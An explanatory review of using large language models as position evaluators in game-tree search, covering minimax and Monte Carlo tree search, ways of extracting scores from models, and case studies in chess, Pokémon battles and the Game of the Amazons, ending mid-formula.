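# Using a language model to evaluate positions in game search: the case for and against, compared with rule-based evaluators

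## Why a game search needs an estimate of who is winning

Most strong programs for chess, Go and similar board games choose a move by game search. The program tries out its possible moves, the opponent's replies and its own answers to those, then plays the move that leads to the best result it can find. Except near the end of a game, the lines it examines stop before anyone has won, so the program needs an evaluator, the part that estimates who stands better in an unfinished game. For decades the evaluator in a chess program was a formula written by hand; in the strongest programs today it is a neural network trained for the game. Large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, are a newer candidate for this role. How well they could do it depends on both the quality of their estimates and how the search uses them.

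### The game tree and perfect play

The games considered here have two players who take turns, with no dice or hidden cards. They are zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. Any such game can be drawn as a tree with the current position as its root. Each legal move is a branch to a new position, and every path ends in a finished game. A ply is one move by one player. Chess players count a turn by each side as a single move, so a checkmate "in five moves" takes nine plies, five by the winner and four by the loser.

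Shannon (1950) explained in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* that the game tree places every chess position in one of three classes: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. Perfect play means that a player never makes a move that worsens the result they can force. The value function gives each position its result when both sides play perfectly: +1 for a White win, 0 for a draw, and −1 for a Black win.

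A program that had the value function would hardly need to search, because it could look one ply ahead and move to the position with the best value. Nim, a game of taking matches from piles, has a usable value function. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one under another, and every column contains an even number of ones, the player about to move is in a losing position. A machine that used this rule to play perfect Nim already existed when Shannon wrote, but nobody has found a comparable shortcut for chess.

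The tree itself still defines the value, through the minimax rule. Let V(s) be the value of position s, seen from White's side:

- if the game is over at s, V(s) is the result: +1, 0 or −1;
- if White is to move, V(s) is the highest V among the positions White can move to;
- if Black is to move, V(s) is the lowest V among the positions Black can move to.

Black takes the lowest value because, in a zero-sum game, White's worst result is Black's best. To find the value of the root, a program starts at the finished games and applies the rule level by level back up the tree. This is easy for noughts and crosses, which has 5,478 legal positions and at most 362,880 sequences of moves, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020).

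### Why chess needs a cut-off

Shannon also estimated the number of possible chess games. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, one move by White and one reply by Black give roughly a thousand possibilities. Forty such pairs, a modest length for a game, give about 10^120. A machine that calculated one complete game every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move, and a machine a billion times faster would still need more than 10^81.

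A lookup table of every position is not feasible either. There are far fewer positions than lines of play, since many orders of moves reach the same position, but Shannon still estimated about 10^43 positions. Tromp (2025) reached a higher estimate in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* by drawing two million positions at random from a larger set that contains all the legal ones and working out what share of the sample could arise in a real game.

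Stopping a search before the game ends is a problem because the rules of chess keep no running score. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Heuristic Evaluations using Implicit Minimax Backups* (Lanctot, Winands and colleagues, 2014) defines a game so that every move that does not end it earns a reward of zero. Under the rules, even winning the opponent's queen is worth nothing. It matters because it usually leads to checkmate later, but a search that stops mid-game lacks that information.

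So the program searches to a fixed depth, say eight plies, and treats the positions there, called leaf positions, as if they were the ends of games. The evaluator gives each one a number, and the minimax rule carries these numbers up to the root as it would carry real results. Carrying scores up the tree is called backup.

A game search can look only a few moves ahead because the number of positions grows exponentially with depth. If every position offers w moves, a search to depth d has w^d leaves, so with 30 moves per position, an eight-ply search has about 656 billion. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that the chess program Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second on the hardware used in the study. At that speed, the eight-ply search would take over two and a half hours. Stockfish's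 developers put the practical limit of a plain minimax search at depth 8, "maybe 10".

Programs search deeper by skipping branches. Alpha-beta pruning, the standard technique, skips the remaining replies to a move once one reply shows that the move is worse than an alternative. This never changes the result of the search, and by the formula in Plaat's book it could, in the best case, complete the eight-ply search with about 1.6 million leaves. Stockfish also discards moves that look unpromising, at the risk of missing a good one, and at depth 50 one recent version searched about 1.5 moves per ply on average. However deep the search goes, it still ends at leaves that each need a score.

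### Centipawns, and one small tree

Shannon sketched an evaluator that counts a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1. It subtracts half a point for each weakness in the pawns, adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available, and then subtracts Black's total from White's. Chess programs usually express such scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so +150 means that White's advantage is worth a pawn and a half, though Stockfish has since tied its unit to the chance of winning.

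The formula gives a nearly continuous range of scores, while the value function it stands in for has only three values. Shannon thought the wider range was appropriate because, for players who make mistakes, it is easy to win with an extra queen and difficult with an extra pawn. The formula fails in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, the formula scores White as a queen ahead for one ply. Chess programs therefore play out pending captures before applying the formula.

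In an example tree two plies deep, White can play A, B or C, and Black has three replies to each. The evaluator has scored the nine leaves in centipawns, from White's point of view.

| White's move | After Black's first reply | After the second | After the third | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +40 | +120 | +60 | +40 | +73 |
| B | +30 | +250 | +90 | +30 | +123 |
| C | −200 | +310 | +150 | −200 | +87 |

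Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so by minimax the three moves are worth +40, +30 and −200, and White plays A. If the evaluator had scored the first leaf under A as +10 instead of +40, A would be worth only +10 and White would play B, which is worth +30. A difference of 0.3 pawns in one of the nine leaves would therefore change White's move.

Other leaf scores could be very wrong without changing White's choice. The +310 under C could be +900, since Black would never allow that position to arise. But if the evaluator scored the −200 position as +200, C would rise to +150 and White would choose it, allowing Black's refutation. The effect of a wrong score depends on where it falls in the tree, which the evaluator can't take into account because it scores each position separately.

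### Monte Carlo tree search

Searching to a fixed depth and scoring the resulting positions with a formula worked for chess but failed for Go. Coulom, in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006), blamed the evaluator: most Go positions are in flux even when no capture is available, so the search seldom reaches a position settled enough to score. The paper introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which soon became the dominant method in Go. It adds one position at a time to its tree and mostly explores the moves that have done well so far, rather than examining every move to a set depth. *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, a 2021 review by Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues, describes the method as a loop of four steps, which the program can stop at any moment and still have a best move to offer.

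1. Selection. The program walks down from the root through the part of the tree it has already stored. At each position it picks the move with the highest w/n + C·√(ln N / n). Here n is the number of times it has tried the move, w is the number of wins that followed for the player making it, N is the number of visits to the position, and C is a constant that the programmer sets.
2. Expansion. On reaching the edge of the stored tree, the program adds a new position to it.
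3. Evaluation. The program estimates the result from the new position. In the original method it does so by a playout: it plays random moves for both sides until the game ends and notes who won.
4. Backup. The program adds the result to the totals of every position it passed through on the way down, and raises their visit counts by one.

The second term in the selection formula is an exploration bonus, which is large for moves the program has rarely tried. Suppose C is 1 and a position has had 110 visits. One move has won 60 times out of 100 and scores 0.60 + 0.22 = 0.82. Another has won 5 out of 10 and scores 0.50 + 0.69 = 1.19, so the program tries it next, despite its poorer record. Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, took the idea from the problem of a gambler facing several slot machines, who must divide the coins between the machine that has paid best and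 others that might pay better. When time runs out, the program usually plays the move it has visited most.

This search differs from minimax in the backup step, where a position's score becomes the average of all the results below it. One strong reply can therefore be hidden by many weak ones. In the small tree above, equal numbers of visits to all nine leaves would give B the highest score, at +123, although Black has a reply that holds it to +30. Baier and Winands (2018), in *MCTS-Minimax Hybrids with State Evaluations*, call such cases traps and give them as part of the reason minimax programs stayed ahead for so long in tactical games such as chess.

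Selection gradually corrects this. At Black's turn the program picks moves that have done well for Black, so it visits the +30 reply more and more often, and the average for B falls towards +30. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the probability of choosing a wrong move at the root falls to zero as the number of simulations grows, but in a game the program has limited time to run them.

Coulom compared the two kinds of backup, averaging and taking the best score, on 1,500 positions from Go games on a small board. After 128 simulations, the average was too low by about 3 points of Go score, while the best score was too high by 37, because with so few samples the move that looks best is mostly the luckiest one. After 262,144 simulations, the average was off by about 0.6 points and the best score by about 0.25. Coulom measured these errors against the program's own estimate after twice as many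 simulations, so they show how fast each rule's estimate settles, not how close it comes to the true value.

A program can also combine playouts with an evaluator. Lanctot and colleagues stored both the average playout result and the minimaxed evaluator score at every position, and selected moves by a weighted mix of the two. In Breakthrough, a race game played with pawn-like pieces, a program that gave the minimax score 40 per cent of the weight won 82 per cent of its games against the same program without that score.

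### What can fill the evaluation step

Neither kind of search depends on where a leaf score comes from. Kocsis and Szepesvári's pseudocode scores a leaf with a single call to a function named "Evaluate", which it leaves undefined.

A random playout requires only the rules of the game. One playout is very weak evidence about a position, so the method averages a great many of them. Baier and Winands describe stopping playouts early and using another evaluator to score the position reached. If the playout is stopped before its first move, the evaluator scores the new leaf directly.

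A hand-written formula like Shannon's is a rule-based evaluator. It is quick to compute, and a person can see how it produced a given score.

A trained network learns to score positions from examples. AlphaZero, described by Silver and colleagues, started from random play and adjusted its network over 44 million games of chess against itself to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and actual results. Using this network in a Monte Carlo tree search, it examined only 80 thousand positions a second and lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) describes the same arrangement, in which a network, rather than playouts, scores the leaves of the search tree. Stockfish now combines alpha-beta search with a small network that returns a score in under a microsecond.

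A language model can fill the same role, in which case it is called a critic. The program writes the position out as text, asks the model who is winning, and converts the answer into a number, because neither minimax nor Monte Carlo tree search can use an answer such as "White is slightly better". The number has to be comparable with the scores of all the other leaves, since minimax ranks them and Monte Carlo tree search adds them together. In the tree above, a discrepancy of 30 centipawns was enough to change the move.

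## How a language model is made to score a position, with one system worked through

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running the model picks one. A search program can therefore get a position's score either from the words of the answer or from the probabilities the model computed.

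### Asking for a number or a verdict

The simplest prompt describes the position and asks for White's advantage in centipawns, or for White's chance of winning on a scale from 0 to 100. It needs one short answer per leaf and works with any model, but the answers are coarser than the scale. In *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026), three models marked 15,406 written answers in several formats. On a 0–100 scale, the models used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible marks, and two of the three gave multiples of five more than 95 per cent of the time. Allowing for how often each mark came up, the scale was equivalent to 7 to 12 equally used levels, only two to three times as many as a scale from 1 to 5.

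The models in that study marked prose, but similar rounding would damage a chess search. In the small tree above, White prefers A to B by 10 centipawns, +40 against +30. A critic that answered in steps of 50 would score both leaves +50, and the program would have to pick between the moves at random. In the marking study, each question had about four answers, and on the 0–100 scale two or more of them tied for the top mark in 40 to 47 per cent of cases.

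The score also depends on the scale in the prompt. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) kept the marking instructions constant and changed only the range of numbers, yet the average result on one benchmark fell by 7.5 points after conversion to a common scale. If a search uses one prompt throughout, a shift that affects every leaf equally doesn't change their order. A change that stretches the scores is more serious when the program adds them to a piece count, because it changes the weight of the model's opinion relative to the pieces.

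The program can ask the model for a label such as "winning", "equal" or "losing" instead of a number, and convert it to +1, 0 or −1, the three values of the value function. A person can check a label more easily than a claim of +85 centipawns, but the search cannot tell apart two positions with the same label. When Gondara and colleagues asked only for "accept" or "reject", the top verdict was a tie in 77 to 78 per cent of cases. In the small tree, White would probably avoid C using labels, because one reply there leads to −200, but the labels would not separate A from B.

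Monte Carlo tree search handles labels better than minimax does because it averages them. For example, three leaves labelled "winning" and one labelled "equal" average to 0.75. The result of a random playout is just as coarse, but results vary between playouts, so averaging many of them distinguishes a good position from a very good one. If a model returns the same label for a position every time, querying it again adds no information.

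A program could also show the model two positions and ask which is better, since minimax needs only a ranking of the positions. But comparing every pair among nine leaves takes 36 calls, and the order in which the positions are presented affects the answer. When Gondara and colleagues built rankings from such comparisons, with four candidates to choose from, one model favoured the candidate listed last in 44.6 per cent of cases and another favoured the candidate listed first in 67.5 per cent. If the order had no effect, both figures would be about 25 per cent. Asking about each pair in both orders balances out the effect but doubles the number of calls.

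### Reading the probabilities behind the answer

Suppose a model scores two positions from 1 to 9. For the first, it gives 6 a probability of 0.5, 7 a probability of 0.4 and 5 a probability of 0.1. For the second, it swaps the probabilities of 5 and 7. The most likely score is 6 for both positions, so the model writes 6 both times, but the probability-weighted averages are 6.3 and 5.7. *TrustJudge* (2025) attributes much of the inconsistency in models' scores to this loss of information, and uses the weighted average to avoid it.

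Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured the gain on pairs of written answers that people had compared. In 92 of 120 test settings, the weighted average agreed with the human choice more often than the most likely mark did. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, accuracy on one benchmark rose from 72.2 to 79.3 per cent. Part of the gain came from breaking ties. The most likely mark was the same for both answers in 35 per cent of pairs, and on those pairs the weighted average was 69 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

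This method needs no extra calls, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, which some providers don't offer. It also works less well when the model writes out its reasoning before giving a mark, because Wang and colleagues found that the model has usually settled on one mark by then. For GPT-4o, the standard deviation of the marks on one benchmark was 0.103 without written reasoning and 0.039 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. They generally got better results without the reasoning when marking prose. Chess may be different, since a few lines of analysis could uncover a capture or a mate that decides the game.

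The LLM-based Actor-Critic, or LAC, reads the probabilities of words instead of marks. Dong, Duan and Zhang (2025), in *Enhancing Decision-Making of Large Language Models via Actor-Critic*, designed it for tasks such as tidying a simulated house, moving through a grid and buying a product from a web shop. The model suggests several actions and predicts a few steps of what would follow each one. The program then reads how likely the model is to continue with the word "GOOD" and how likely with "BAD", and computes

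Q = ln( P(GOOD) / P(BAD) ).

If "GOOD" has a probability of 0.6 and "BAD" 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, Q is ln(0.6 / 0.2) = ln 3, or about 1.10. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−Q)) converts Q into a chance of success, here 0.75.

LAC multiplies the model's original probability of suggesting each action by e^(αQ), where α sets how far to trust the critic, and chooses the action with the highest resulting weight. With α at 1, an action with a probability of 0.5 and even odds of success gets a weight of 0.5, while an action with a probability of 0.2 and odds of three to one gets 0.6, so LAC chooses the second.

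Dong and colleagues also tried asking the model to write down its chance of success, but the answer was often an uninformative 0.5. In the web shop, LAC completed 24 to 33 per cent of purchases correctly with this method, depending on the model, against 32 to 46 per cent when it read the probabilities. The comparison may be unreliable, because the paper prints the same four success rates, 27, 29, 33 and 24 per cent, for a different variant of LAC, and one of the two rows may be a copying error. Average reward, which gives credit for a partly suitable purchase, differed much less. Reading the probabilities raised it by 0.02 to 0.03 for three models and lowered it slightly for the fourth.

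Some evidence also suggests that Q tracks progress. Over 134 household tasks, Q tended to rise during successful attempts (an average correlation of 0.34 with the number of steps taken) and to fall during failed ones (−0.41). Such a trend helps detect when a plan is going wrong. Game search is harder because it requires reliably ranking positions that may be almost equally good.

A chess program could use the same formula with two changes. The rules give the exact position after each move, so the model would not have to predict it. The program would also need a third word, for draws, because LAC treats every task as ending in success or failure. The score could then be the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw.

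### Averaging repeated answers

If a program can't read the token probabilities, it can estimate the weighted average by asking the same question several times and averaging the answers. The temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, must be above zero, because at zero the model always writes the most likely token. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that at least one rating in five differed from the most frequent rating among ten samples.

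Averaging reduces this noise slowly. If single answers have a standard deviation of 60 centipawns, the average of nine has a standard deviation of 20 but takes nine times the computation. Setting the temperature to zero hides the scatter but doesn't make the answer more accurate. Averaging also doesn't correct systematic errors. If a model overrates attacks on the king by a pawn in every answer, the average will also be a pawn too high. Averaging is most useful when the model reasons before answering, because each sample can then follow a different line of analysis.

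### GPT-4 as pruner and critic

In *Can Large Language Models Play Games?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a chess program that used GPT-4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, as both the critic and the pruner, without training it further for the task. As the pruner, GPT-4 named a few candidate moves in each position, and the search ignored all the others. The program ran 50 simulations to choose a move.

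1. In the current position, the program asks GPT-4 for the best move 20 times, at a temperature of 0.7. The different moves it gets back are the candidates.
2. It selects the candidate with the highest sum of average score so far and exploration bonus.
3. It does the same for the opponent, selecting the reply with the lowest average score minus the bonus.
4. It repeats this to a depth of 10. In the paper's notation one step of depth is a move by each side, so this is 20 plies.
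5. It scores the position it has reached, and adds the score to the totals of every position along the way.

This version of Monte Carlo tree search, unlike the original, goes to the full depth in every simulation, so it uses the pruner far more than the critic. Fifty simulations need at most 50 scores from the critic, but they can pass through about 950 different positions, and the pruner must list candidates for each one.

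The pruner can also permanently exclude a move from the search. If GPT-4 names a move in 10 per cent of its answers, the chance that it never appears in 20 answers is 0.9^20, or 12 per cent. For a move it names in 5 per cent of its answers, the chance is 36 per cent. The pruner can omit the opponent's replies in the same way, so the search may favour a move because its refutation was left out.

### One position through the formula

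For the score at the end of each line, Guo and colleagues added a piece count to GPT-4's opinion:

V = (own material − opponent's material) / 1,000 + (GPT-4's positional score) / 1,000.

Both parts are in centipawns before the division. A pawn counts 100, a knight or bishop 325, a rook 500 and a queen 900. The program prompted GPT-4 to judge factors such as piece coordination, pawn structure and attacking chances, and to ignore the value of the pieces. It used a single number written by GPT-4 at a temperature of zero, which is the simplest of the methods above. Both sides have made the same number of moves when a line ends, so "own" always refers to the side the program is playing.

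Suppose the program plays White and has given up a pawn for an attack. Each side has a queen, two rooks, a bishop and a knight, but White has six pawns and Black has seven. White's pieces add up to 3,150 and Black's to 3,250, so the piece count contributes −0.10. If GPT-4 scores White's attack at +150 centipawns, that contributes +0.15, and V is +0.05. The search would have avoided this position based on the piece count alone, but GPT-4's score makes it slightly favorable.

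The sum is correct only if GPT-4 leaves material out of its score. Chess commentary and chess engines normally score the position as a whole, material included. If GPT-4 did the same, it would subtract the missing pawn from the +150 and return +50. The piece count would then subtract the pawn again, giving V = −0.10 + 0.05 = −0.05, and White's sacrifice would look like a mistake because the pawn was counted twice. With an extra queen, the same error would be 900 centipawns. Guo and colleagues reported no check on whether GPT-4 followed the instruction to leave material out.

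A finished game scores 10 for the winner, or 0 if it is a draw. A full set of pieces is worth 4,000 centipawns (800 for the pawns, 1,300 for the knights and bishops, 1,000 for the rooks and 900 for the queen), or 4.0 after the division, so no ordinary advantage in material can outweigh a checkmate. Counting only piece values, a side could pass 10 only by promoting all eight pawns to queens against a bare king. The formula does not, however, limit GPT-4's part of the score.

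Because the program averages its leaf scores, such a large reward for winning lets a single checkmate raise a position's score considerably. If one simulation in 50 ends in checkmate and the others score zero, the average is 0.2, as much as an advantage of two pawns, even though that checkmate may depend on a blunder the opponent would never make.

Ordinary scores, by contrast, are small beside the exploration bonus, which in these experiments was 1.25·√(N/n), with N the visits to the position and n the visits to the move. Take two candidates whose average scores differ by a pawn, or 0.1. Out of 50 visits, the better one would get about 26 and the other 24. If they differed by a whole queen, the split would be about 36 to 14. Running more simulations would not sharpen it, since the bonus depends only on the ratio of N to n. (For their proof that the search converges, Guo and colleagues used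 a bonus that fades, with the fourth root of N in place of the square root.)

The averages therefore give considerable weight to replies that a good opponent would reject, as with move B in the small tree. Under these settings, the piece count and the critic do little to direct the search towards the best replies, and the pruner's choice of candidates does more.

### Results against Stockfish, and the missing comparison

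The program played White against Stockfish at levels 1, 2 and 3, which are far below the engine's full strength. A win scored 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, and the table gives the average score per game.

| Program | Against level 1 | Against level 2 | Against level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as pruner and critic, 50 simulations | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4 alone | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Plain tree search, 100,000 simulations | 0 | 0 | 0 |

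The combined program more than doubled GPT-4's score at level 1. At level 3 it nearly broke even, whereas GPT-4 alone almost always lost. Guo and colleagues did not state how many games they played. If they played 20 per level, as in their Go experiment, the standard error of a score near one half would be about 0.11. Chance could then easily explain the difference between 0.78 and 0.73, but would be unlikely to explain the gap between 0.78 and 0.35.

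Two further experiments in the paper don't show how much of the improvement came from the critic, because neither had one. In chess puzzles and in Go on a 5×5 board, the games were short enough to play to the end, and the program used the real result, scored as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

The puzzles do show what a pruner can achieve. Guo and colleagues took 100 highly rated puzzles for each length of mate from three to eight moves, and used the cheaper model GPT-3.5 to propose moves. With all legal moves allowed, tree search solved 1 per cent of the mates in three using 50 simulations and 33 per cent using 10,000. It solved 74 per cent using 50 simulations when restricted to the model's candidates. This success rate fell to 19 per cent for mates in five but, oddly, rose to 43 per cent for mates in eight. Perhaps there were fewer long puzzles to choose from, so the top hundred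 were less difficult, but the paper gives no explanation.

The program with the pruner won by an average of 11.9 points over 20 games on the small Go board against a tree search with 1,000 simulations. Plain search won by 1.3 points with 50 simulations and by 9.5 with 10,000. The model by itself lost by 8. So in both games, adding the pruner helped more than a two-hundredfold increase in simulations.

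In full games of chess, Guo and colleagues ran plain tree search in two versions. One played every line out to the end of the game, and the other stopped at depth 10 and used the piece count. Both lost every game. The second version had the same piece count and search depth as the full system, but it lacked both GPT-4's opinion and the pruner, so the comparison doesn't isolate the critic's effect. Without a pruner, its 100,000 simulations had to cover all legal moves for 20 plies. With about 30 moves in each position, most of the leaves it scored would have followed from poor play by both sides. The pruner alone could account for the rise from 0 to 0.78.

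The comparison with GPT-4 alone has a similar problem, because the combined program added the search, the piece count and the critic together. Isolating the critic's effect would require testing the same program with its pruner and piece count but without the critic. Removing one component at a time like this is called an ablation. Dong and colleagues ran one for LAC and found that performance fell in the household and grid tasks when they removed the critic. Guo and colleagues reported none for the chess program, and the public record of *Can Large Language Models Play Games?* shows no revision after the submission of 8 March 2024.

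## The case for a language-model critic

Guo and colleagues showed that a search can use a language model to evaluate chess positions, but not that the evaluations helped. The case for a critic rests more broadly on what a language model could add to a search that a formula or a trained network can't. Most of the evidence comes from games other than chess.

### No training and no formula

Other good evaluators need knowledge of the game or training before the first game. Shannon had to know that a bishop is worth about three pawns, and AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself. A language-model critic needs only a description of the position and a question about it. *LLM-First Search* (2025) describes a tree search that uses one prompt to get the value of a state from the model and another to get the probability of each action. These answers replace both the playouts and the trained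 network.

*PokéChamp* (Karten, Nguyen and Jin, 2025) makes the same argument for Pokémon battles. Each player has a team of six creatures with one in play, and on each turn either attacks with it or switches to another. A player loses when all six have run out of hit points. The program queries an off-the-shelf language model, which the researchers did not train for the game and could replace with another.

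The argument ought to be strongest for games that few people play, since nobody has written a good formula for them or collected many expert games. The Game of the Amazons nearly fits this description. Each player has four pieces that move like chess queens on a 10×10 board. After moving, a piece shoots an arrow that blocks a square for the rest of the game, and the first player unable to move loses. Qian, Li and colleagues (2026) had few game records to learn from, so in *Resource-constrained Amazons chess decision framework integrating large language models and graph attention* they asked GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI, to score moves. The model received the rules, the board and a move just played, and returned two numbers between 0 and 1, one for the movement and one for the arrow. Small neural networks were then trained on these scores.

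The search never uses GPT-4o-mini during a game, so the model is not a critic in this system. The study is an attempt to build an evaluator beforehand, but it also tests whether an untrained model's judgements can replace an expert's. With a search of 50 nodes, the finished program won 66.5 per cent of 200 games against GPT-4o-mini choosing its own moves. With 30 nodes, it won 45 per cent.

People had already supplied much of the knowledge, though. The networks take as input five hand-designed measures of a position, such as which side can reach more squares first and how freely its pieces can move. No experiment replaced GPT-4o-mini's marks with marks from another source, so it is unknown how much GPT-4o-mini's marks contributed. GPT-4o-mini also had trouble keeping track of where the pieces stood. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their program trails engines such as Invader, which use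 hand-written rules developed over decades for the game.

A more basic difficulty is that a language model has usually read little about a game that lacks expert records. In *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested three models, including GPT-4o, without further training on a 5×5 version of Breakthrough, a race game with pawn-like pieces. The best model correctly named the side with the advantage 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

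### What a piece count leaves out

Two chess positions can have the same pieces even though Black's king sits behind three unmoved pawns in one and stands in the middle of the board near White's queen in the other. A piece count gives both the same score. If the second position leads to checkmate within a few plies, the search will find it anyway, but if the attack takes fifteen plies to break through, only the evaluator's score can reflect the danger.

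Chess books and websites discuss exposed kings, weak pawns and long-term plans at length, and language models are trained on much of this writing. Karten and colleagues similarly argue that traditional methods struggle to evaluate a Pokémon position, while a language model can draw on common sense and on what players have written online. A model can also, in principle, weigh a factor differently depending on the position, whereas Shannon's formula deducts half a point for a weak pawn even if the opponent can never attack it.

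PokéChamp's critic prompt lists such factors. The score should rise with the effectiveness of the side's attacks, the number of creatures it has left and its chance of winning. It should fall with excessive switching, slower creatures, effective attacks by the opponent, and the number and strength of the opponent's remaining creatures. The paper gives no weights, so the model presumably determines how much each factor matters. Writing the list still required knowledge of the game, and one factor, the chance of winning, is the quantity the critic is supposed to estimate.

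Naming a factor in a prompt does not guarantee that the model weighs it properly. Some Pokémon players stall, using creatures that heal themselves and wear the opponent down with small amounts of damage over many turns. PokéChamp handled this strategy badly because it kept switching creatures when it should have left one in play, even though its prompt counts excessive switching against a position. In one game it withdrew a creature that had a strong attack against the opponent's, and the replacement fainted from hazards on the field. Karten and colleagues blame both a shallow search and a value estimate that may put too much emphasis on immediate damage. A piece count has a similar fault because it also favors immediate gains.

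### Hidden information, chance and conversation

Unlike chess, Pokémon battles involve hidden information and chance. Players don't know the opponent's full team, its available attacks or its exact strength. Attacks can miss, and both players choose their actions at the same time. Karten and colleagues estimate that the first turn alone has around 10^354 possible situations. A formula for evaluating these positions is hard to write because the program has only part of the information. A language model can process the battle so far as text and use information about typical teams to fill some of the gaps.

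PokéChamp uses the language model in a minimax search to propose its own actions, predict the opponent's actions and score the leaf positions.

1. The program estimates the hidden facts from statistics on human games, helped by the model's guesses about the strength of the opponent's creatures.
2. The model proposes a few actions. The program adds the attack that a damage calculator rates best, and the switch that Abyssal, a rule-based program, would make.
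3. The model proposes the opponent's likely actions.
4. A simulator works out the position that follows from each pair of actions. To save time, it uses expected values in place of random outcomes.
5. After a fixed number of turns, the model scores each position reached, and the program carries the scores back to the root.

For a search one turn deep, the program picks the action a with the highest value of

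min over b of E[ V(x′) ],

where b is the opponent's action, x′ is the next position as PokéChamp sees it, E is the average over chance and V is the critic's score. Suppose attacking would score 70 if the opponent stays in and 30 if it switches, while switching would score 50 and 45. The worst cases are 30 and 45, so PokéChamp switches.

This rule rates PokéChamp's actions as if the opponent could see them before replying. When both sides choose at once, that is cautious and can be uninformative. In rock-paper-scissors, every choice loses to something, so the rule rates all three equally, and its ratings don't reveal the best strategy, which is to pick among them at random. Karten and colleagues leave open how their rule relates to optimal play.

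PokéChamp was tested with GPT-4o, a large model from OpenAI, and with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Its main opponents were Abyssal and PokéLLMon, an earlier program that chooses its actions by prompting a language model. With GPT-4o, PokéChamp beat PokéLLMon in 76 per cent of games. With Llama, it won 64 per cent, even though PokéLLMon was using GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of games each program won against Abyssal in four settings. Terastallization lets a player change a creature's type once per battle, and Dynamax temporarily makes a creature stronger.

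| Program | Custom teams, with Terastallization | Identical teams, without it | Random teams, no Dynamax | Random teams, with Dynamax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PokéChamp with GPT-4o | 84 | 90 | 70 | 56 |
| PokéChamp with Llama-3.1-8B | 56 | 83 | 64 | 52 |
| PokéLLMon with GPT-4o | 40 | 60 | 56 | 36 |
| Damage calculator alone | 44 | 56 | 44 | 16 |

According to the paper, each pairing played at least 25 games. The percentages for custom teams are all multiples of four, which suggests exactly 25. If so, the standard error is about 7 percentage points for the 84% score and 10 for the 56% score, so only the 84% score is clearly better than an even result.

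PokéChamp also played about 50 games against people on a public website in September 2024. It lost about a third of them by running out of time, since a player has 150 seconds for the whole game plus up to 15 more per turn. It won 76 per cent of the rest, or about half of all its games. Its headline estimated rating of 1300–1500, which would place it in the top 10 to 30 per cent of players, leaves out the losses on time, even though they are a drawback of using a language model in the search.

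### What the critic contributed to PokéChamp

Karten and colleagues report no ablation of the value module. The closest comparison is in the last row of the table, where the damage calculator plays without a language model. It won 44 per cent of its games with custom teams, while the full system with GPT-4o won 84 per cent. That gap is too large to be chance, but it reflects the combined effect of everything the full system adds: the model's proposals for both sides, a minimax search, a switch borrowed from Abyssal and the critic.

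The critic probably mattered little in one of the paper's tests. In 1,000 battles with a single creature on each side, PokéChamp won 86 per cent and PokéLLMon 76 per cent. Karten and colleagues say the damage calculator was a key reason for the difference, because neither program could switch creatures.

Errors in predicting the opponent's actions also limit how much a critic can help. In battles reconstructed from human games, the model's top prediction matched the player's choice 13 to 16 per cent of the time, depending on the players' ratings. The choice was among its top five predictions in only 39 to 53 per cent of cases. In the example above, if the model failed to predict the opponent's switch, attacking would look like a sure 70, and PokéChamp would attack even if its leaf scores were perfect. The program's losses, like its wins, are therefore weak evidence about the quality of its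 critic.

Pokémon may have good evaluators after all. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest held in the second half of 2025. The organisers gave entrants an extended version of PokéChamp, as well as networks trained on millions of human and computer-played battles by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. The leading entrants in the battling contest all used reinforcement learning or tree search instead of a language model's reasoning. Teams that had built on the trained networks took 13 of the 16 places in the final tournaments. FoulPlay, a search program, won the tournament in the format that PokéChamp was designed for.

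Time pressure partly explains this. When language-model agents ran short of time, they often fell back on simpler methods or lost on the clock. The organisers have since set up a separate ranking with almost unlimited thinking time. The result still narrows the case for a language-model critic. Hidden information and chance make an evaluation formula hard to write, but a trained network can learn to play well if someone can generate enough games.

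A formula seems least likely to work in conversational games, because part of the position consists of what the players have said. The evidence for a critic is also thinnest for these games. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) includes The Chameleon, a party game in which players give clues about a secret word that one of them doesn't know, and measures how well models infer hidden facts from the play so far. A critic would need that ability, but would also have to turn the inference into a score that a search could use.

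### Reasons that a person can read

A language-model critic can return a written explanation with its evaluation, while a trained network returns only a number. The explanation may be more useful than the number to someone studying a game or trying to find out why a program played a strange move. Feng and colleagues use the written assessment itself as the value of a position.

Ordinary reinforcement learning often improves a value estimate by comparing it with the estimates for positions a few moves later. Feng and colleagues do the same in words:

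V_new(s) = G₁( G₂(d₁, V(s₁)), …, G₂(d_K, V(s_K)) ).

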